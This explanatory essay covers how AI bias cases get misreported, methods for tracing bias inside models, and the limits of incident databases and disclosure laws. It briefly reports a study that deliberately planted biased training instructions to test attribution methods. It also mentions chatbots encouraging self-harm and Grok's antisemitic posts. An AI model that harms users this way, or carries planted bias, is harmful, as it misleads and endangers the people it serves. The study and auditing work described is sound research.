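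Bias in a product can also have two causes. Suppose the data covers only 100 women and the label is the recruiters' biased decisions. If engineers replace only the label, the data still contains just five résumés that mention the scheme, and the model still ignores it. If they only add women, the model is trained on hundreds of the scheme's graduates, all marked as rejected. Neither change helps by itself, but together they close the gap. So when a repair fails, the part the engineers changed may still have been at fault.

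### How guesses harden into facts

People often drop the "probably" from a guess about a cause when they repeat it. Dastin reported that Amazon's models learned from résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. Two days later Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, suggested in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that the tool penalized women's colleges because few existing Amazon engineers had "presumably" attended them. IBM's online explainer *What is algorithmic bias?* (Jonker and Rogers, 2024) cites her article for the statement that Amazon trained the tool on résumés "from past hires".

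Dastin did not report that. The difference matters because it can change both the size of the penalty and the remedy.

FreeAcademy's *Bias & Fairness Case Studies*, an online lesson, advises students to describe its cases in job interviews. It dates the Amazon project to 2014–2018, but Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, and 2018 is the year Reuters published its story. On the Apple Card, the lesson notes that nobody had disclosed the full model, then states that the bank's algorithm "appeared to use proxy variables that disadvantaged women applicants". It also says that hospitals corrected the health risk score, but Obermeyer told senators in 2024 that he did not know which version was on sale.

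Tentative claims about training data are especially likely to be repeated as fact, because few people can check them. Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the face-analysis companies' data, yet FreeAcademy, IBM's explainer and Bhatia's list of ten cases, *AI bias* (2026), all present unrepresentative training data as the established cause of the errors. Bhatia also presents it as the established cause in speech recognition, although Koenecke and colleagues had called a shortage of recordings only the likely cause.

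Retellings can also inflate a study's numbers. *Introducing the Team Card* (Modise, Alborzi Avanaki and colleagues, 2025) states that Obermeyer and colleagues demonstrated racial disparities in the programme enrolment of more than 200 million people a year. The original article gives roughly 200 million as an industry estimate of how many people such tools score. The study examined enrolment at one hospital, where enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the observations. If that share held nationwide, 200 million scores would lead to about 2.6 million programme places.

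Later accounts can also understate how widely a finding applies. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, writes that Obermeyer and colleagues explicitly warned that their results might not apply beyond one medical centre. But in the main text of their article, they describe the algorithm as "not unique", argue that the mechanisms "likely operate elsewhere", and report that the manufacturer confirmed the results on its own national data.

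### Does bias enter "at the data layer"?

Bhatia concludes that, across the ten cases, "bias enters at the data layer". The list appears on the website of Prolific, a company that supplies participants for research and AI testing, and ends with an advertisement for the company's pool of more than 200,000 people. Prolific's commercial interest does not make the conclusion wrong, but several of the cases do not fit it.

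One of the ten is iTutorGroup, whose software allegedly contained age limits that somebody had typed in and that better training data would not have changed. Another is COMPAS, where data from more people would not remove the conflict between the two sides' measures of fairness. Cases outside the list fit no better, such as Gemini, where Google overcorrected, and Grok, whose antisemitic posts xAI blamed on instructions.

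For the health risk score, the claim is right in the sense that a label is part of the data. Obermeyer and colleagues write that developers must change the data they feed the algorithm, "specifically, the labels we give it". But Bhatia blames historical data that did not represent the people the model would serve, and recommends a more representative pool of participants. The manufacturer's test contradicts that explanation, because changing only the label removed most of the bias.

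Jonker and Rogers have a similar difficulty. They write that the cause of algorithmic bias is how a team "collects and codes the training data", but then list the algorithm's design and how people interpret its results as further causes. Their account illustrates why Suresh and Guttag consider "biased data" too coarse a diagnosis.

### What a case study can prove

Case studies are still useful, because a single well-measured case can disprove a general claim, however unusual the case is. The health risk score did not use race, yet it gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients. This refutes some people's argument that software cannot treat racial groups unequally if it never receives anyone's race.

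Case studies also suggest mechanisms for others to test. The crops that Twitter users posted led the company to run a larger test, and research on gender classifiers raised a concern about face recognition that NIST later tested.

In some cases, researchers have run experiments that change one part of a system and hold the rest constant, as with the health score's label. These experiments show what that part does in that system. Whether the finding applies to other products depends on whether they share the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can also help explain why products differ, which a count of biased products cannot do. For example, the spending gap behind the health score's bias was absent from Rode and Leida's sample, which may be why they found almost no disparity in two other models that predict cost.

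A case without such an experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou examines three failures of medical AI, including the health risk score, and suggests that hospital staff knew too little about AI to catch the problems. She says the cases are illustrations, not a typical sample or proof of her explanation, which is reasonable when their causes are unsettled.

### Tracing bias inside a model

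Two groups of technical methods try to find causes more directly. *Training data attribution* looks for the examples that led a model to produce a given output. The influence of a training example *z* can be defined as:

Influence of *z* = ln P(output | trained with *z*) − ln P(output | trained without *z*)

If a model gives a biased sentence a probability of 0.3, and would have given it 0.2 without a particular web page in its training data, that page's influence is ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41. Measuring influence exactly for every training example would mean retraining the model once per example, so researchers estimate it.

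*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two ways, once to make a given output more likely and once to make it less likely. It then compares how well the two versions predict each training example, and uses the difference to estimate how much that example influenced the output. The estimates agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch.

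Researchers can test an attribution method by creating a bias whose source they already know. *f-INE* (2025) added 50 biased instructions about each of several people, including Joe Biden, to a clean training set. In one example, a list of Biden's diplomatic initiatives ends with critics' doubts about whether they were just for show. Training on these instructions made the model more negative about those people, and an attribution method should trace that negativity back to the instructions. The method also has to allow for chance, because training a model twice on the same data can give different results.

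Checking the estimates takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics processor time, or nearly eight months on a single processor, to validate the attributions by retraining models.

Other methods look for a bias in a model's internal workings. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, changed how strongly a model represents sex or race without changing the text it reads. At a chosen layer, the model represents a text as a list of numbers, *h*. The team found a direction *v* in these numbers that corresponds to, for example, femininity as opposed to masculinity. It removed whatever signal the text already carried along that direction, written ρ, and added a controlled amount λ:

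*h*′ = *h* − ρ*v̂* + λ*v*

Here *v̂* is *v* scaled to a length of one. The team raised λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and recorded the model's decisions. The slope of the line through the results measures how much the decisions depend on the concept. If sex makes no difference, the slope should be close to zero.

The team compared this method with ordinary input tests on four simulated tasks. In credit scoring, changing an applicant's stated sex changed how often Llama 3.1 predicted "bad credit" by less than one percentage point, but the internal test gave a slope of about five points against men. In simulated trials, changing a defendant's dialect changed the conviction rate of Saul-7B, a model for legal texts, by 2.9 points, while the internal test gave a slope of 19.7 towards convicting Black defendants. Both methods found little bias in most models' decisions on university admissions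 and medical questions, so the internal test does not always find bias.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because an input test measures the difference between actual texts, while the slope measures the effect of a full unit of λ, and an ordinary application may carry a much weaker signal. The size of the slope also depends on how the direction was found. When the team used a different set of texts to define race, Saul-7B's slope fell from 19.7 to 4.6 but kept the same sign. The input tests were even less stable. Stating the defendant's race instead of using dialect changed Saul-7B's result from 2.9 points against Black defendants to 14.7 points in their favour.

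Cyberey and colleagues also found that the results of input tests were closer to the internal results when the texts contained strong indirect clues to sex. This suggests that the internal method detects a real risk that simple swaps miss. The internal method can show that a decision depends on sex or race inside the model, but not whether that dependence came from web text, human ratings or another stage of training.

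These experiments used openly available models and simulated tasks, or biases that the researchers had planted. Applying the same methods to a closed commercial product requires its weights, and attribution also requires its training data. Stable Diffusion is a partial exception, because researchers could compare its pictures with the public collection it was trained on. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in one such collection to help researchers audit its biases and how they transfer to models.

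For most other products, only the company could do the tracing, and it would also choose the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

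## Which cases become public

Even a complete explanation of one biased product does not show how common such products are. To estimate that, a researcher would need to list the products in use, select some at random, and test each one selected. If 10 of 40 randomly chosen products failed, the share of failures among all products would probably lie between about 12% and 38%.

Famous cases such as Amazon's résumé scorer and Google's Gemini became public in different ways, but each time somebody noticed a problem, had a reason to publicise it and found an audience. Nobody knows how many other products had a similar problem that went unnoticed, or how many had none, so even a long list of cases can't be used to estimate how common such problems are.

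### Three collections of incidents

Public databases hold far more cases than any list of famous ones, but they depend on much the same news coverage.

| Database | What it admits | How entries arrive | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system | Anyone can submit; editors review | Entry numbers up to 1618 by July 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Anyone can submit; staff review | 905 entries in May 2024 |
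| OECD monitor | Events in which AI led to harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards) | Software groups and classifies news articles | About 18,700 entries by early November 2026 |

The databases differ partly because people disagree about what counts as AI and as harm. The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of AI and accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that AIAAIC also includes controversies that may not qualify elsewhere, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes warnings, such as a Dutch regulator's concern that debt collectors' AI could discriminate, which it listed in October 2026 and classed as a hazard because no harm had been reported.

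The OECD's total is so large partly because it includes duplicates. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the records of all three databases and removed reports without actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 from the OECD and 2,872 from the other two.

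A small number of people decide what enters the AIID. By May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of its incidents, and its most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by the Guardian. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents concerned the United States.

One editor's interests can also change the totals. The AIID added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July. The later batch contains at least 15 entries about Kosovo. In the August roundup, Atherton explains that he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same batch also includes an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, based on a face recognition lead.

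### From event to entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into an incident database as a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection) and recognise that AI was responsible (attribution). A record must survive (recording) and reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

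An image generator might draw a racist caricature when a user asks for a portrait of a footballer. The user would see the problem at once, know that AI made the picture and have a copy of it. If she posted it, millions of people could have seen it by evening and the company could have apologised. Newspapers would cover the apology, so the OECD's software would find the story and a volunteer would submit it to the AIID. The case would fit both definitions because the picture insults a real person.

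A lender's software could score people from certain neighbourhoods a few points too low without the public finding out. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so nobody would notice the gap without comparing thousands of scores. Applicants may blame a loan officer or their own credit history. The lender may not record applicants' race, and an analyst who finds the gap may have signed a confidentiality agreement. An editor may reject a story that has no date and no identifiable victim, and if a small trade journal does report it, the databases may miss the article.

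The pass rates in this table are invented, but they show how the stages combine. Each case starts with 10,000 events.

| Stage | Images that pass | Images left | Scoring gaps that pass | Gaps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 90% | 9,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,100 | 30% | 300 |
| Recording | 90% | 7,290 | 50% | 150 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 5,832 | 20% | 30 |
| Capture | 80% | 4,666 | 50% | 15 |
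| Scope | 90% | 4,199 | 80% | 12 |

The database ends up with 350 offensive images for every scoring gap, although the two were originally equally common. The largest difference at any single stage is a factor of nine, but the differences multiply across stages. Even if scoring gaps had originally been ten times as common as offensive images, they would make up less than 3% of the entries.

Mengesha and colleagues give a similar example of a harm that is unlikely to enter a database. A credit model in a non-English-speaking country penalises applicants from certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern. They place bias cases that reach the courts between the harms that are likely to enter a database and those that are not, because court cases leave records but take time and money to pursue. Records of harm in other areas are also selective. *Safe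 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources cover sudden, alarming events more than harms that build up slowly.

An entry also doesn't indicate how many people were affected. The AIID has one entry for the chat service Discord reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake, and one for a single driver's crash. A scoring gap that affected 100,000 applicants would probably also be one entry.

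### The missing denominator

Even if every entry described one harmed person, the number of entries would combine three quantities:

Reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that become reports

Suppose people use a product a million times in its first year. It harms someone once in 10,000 uses, and 10% of the harms are reported, so there are 100 harms and 10 reports. The next year the company halves the rate of harm, but use grows to 4 million and newspapers take more interest, so 15% of harms are reported. There are now 200 harms and 30 reports, three times as many reports as the year before, although each use is half as risky.

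Comparisons between companies have the same problem. As of May 2024, the AIID listed 39 incidents involving systems deployed by Tesla, 36 by Facebook and 28 by Google. Working out which company's products were riskier would require dividing the number of harms by the amount of use, but companies rarely publish usage figures. It would also require knowing whether journalists were equally likely to report on each company. Without both, a count of incidents cannot show that bias is growing or that one company is worse than another.

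The percentage of a database's entries that concern bias also depends on which incidents its editors collect. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses data from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, in which 243 of 1,498 incidents, or 16%, concern discrimination or toxic content. That share would fall if editors spent a month collecting scams, even if the amount of discrimination stayed the same. The OECD observes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but this compares incidents with news coverage, not with how much AI is used.

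Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the amount of use and the harm per use separately, and test this on chatbots' responses to people who talk about suicide. Using figures from OpenAI and web traffic data, they estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025 among American users. But the total number of conversations about suicide rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from roughly 60% to a third. The estimate assumes that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, and the team's model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell. A similar estimate for biased hiring or lending would require the number of people the software scored and the share it treated unfairly, and neither figure is public.

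Comparing periods is safer than comparing totals because a constant reporting bias cancels out, but the Kosovo entries show that this bias sometimes changes.

### What editors can and cannot record

Some kinds of bias are hard to record as incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. The database's editors also had to decide whether to record one incident or one for each family. Other harms may be visible only across a population. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted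 the result, but it is hard to say which viewers this harmed.

Causes are even harder to establish, because the editors work mainly from news reports, legal documents and other public sources, which often leave out how the system worked. Paeth and colleagues add that some facts cannot be known, because a company may have kept no logs and because showing that AI caused a harm requires knowing what would have happened without it. They expect some of these gaps to remain even with compulsory reporting.

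One of the AIID's classification schemes deals with this through "confidence modifiers", which mark each technical cause as known or only potential. Annotators also record the passage that supports each label and their reasoning, so that others can later upgrade or downgrade it. With Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, an annotator who had read only news reports could list skewed training data only as a potential cause of the offensive posts. Counts that combine known and potential causes therefore include unconfirmed ones. By 2024 annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents.

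Companies could fill some of the gaps but seldom do. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that 48 of 962 AIID incidents had a report tagged as an official response. It concludes that the database is more useful for studying how companies and the public react than for learning why systems fail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly argues that voluntary databases lack records, such as logs of what a system did, that are needed to identify causes.

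### Alternatives to collecting cases

One alternative is to test a defined set of products repeatedly. NIST does this for face recognition, and Raji and Buolamwini did it when they repeated the Gender Shades audit. Because every product is given the same test, researchers can compare results between companies and over time, and the results include products that pass as well as those that fail. But a laboratory test of face recognition would not have revealed that Rite Aid used poor photographs, and NIST tests only the algorithms that developers choose to submit.

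Regulators can demand records that cover people who never complained and never knew they had reason to, as New York's financial regulator did in the Apple Card inquiry. But regulators have to decide which companies to investigate, and that inquiry began after complaints on Twitter. A lender whose customers never compare their credit limits may not attract an inquiry, so complaints still affect which companies regulators examine.

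A third approach is to make companies disclose problems. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but these go to the authorities, not the public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, laws in California and New York State cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches or loss of control. These laws would not cover an ordinary gap between groups in hiring or lending.

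American securities law applies to more companies. Firms registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well this works for the 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had made filings both before and after. They used language models to label the type of harm in each incident and each filing, and checked samples against a human coder. In half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of harm before or after. For discrimination, the share was between 55% and 64%. Companies that had not already mentioned discrimination as a risk began to do so after an incident in only one of 82 cases.

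Disclosure has since become much more common. For discrimination and toxic content that demeaned groups of people without costing them money, companies failed to disclose the risk in 85% of incidents before 2024, but in only 3% since. However, a filing counts as disclosure even if it mentions the risk only in general terms. In August 2018 Microsoft warned investors that datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". That November, a study found that Microsoft's face software read Black basketball players' expressions as more negative than white players', and the incident counts as disclosed. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. The filings also don't cover private companies and public bodies, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC.

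#### New York City's audit law

New York City requires more direct disclosure. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the same ratios as in the four-fifths test, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no pass mark, and it covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case.

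Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. The law applies only to tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other employers did not necessarily break it. Here too the denominator is missing, because the number of employers that used such a tool is unknown. If 20 of the 391 did, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance; if 200 did, they would mean 9%.

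The published audits are not a random sample either, since an employer with poor results has more reason to conclude that the law does not apply to its software.

Enforcement has depended largely on complaints. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two in the law's first two years. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how it scored others, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

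A public register of tools would help with this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a NIST workshop, suggests keeping a database of AI systems before any incident occurs, along with a compulsory federal repository and an anonymous channel for engineers. Auditors could draw samples from a register, and it would show which employers should have published an audit. It would still miss any tool that its owner decides does not count as AI.
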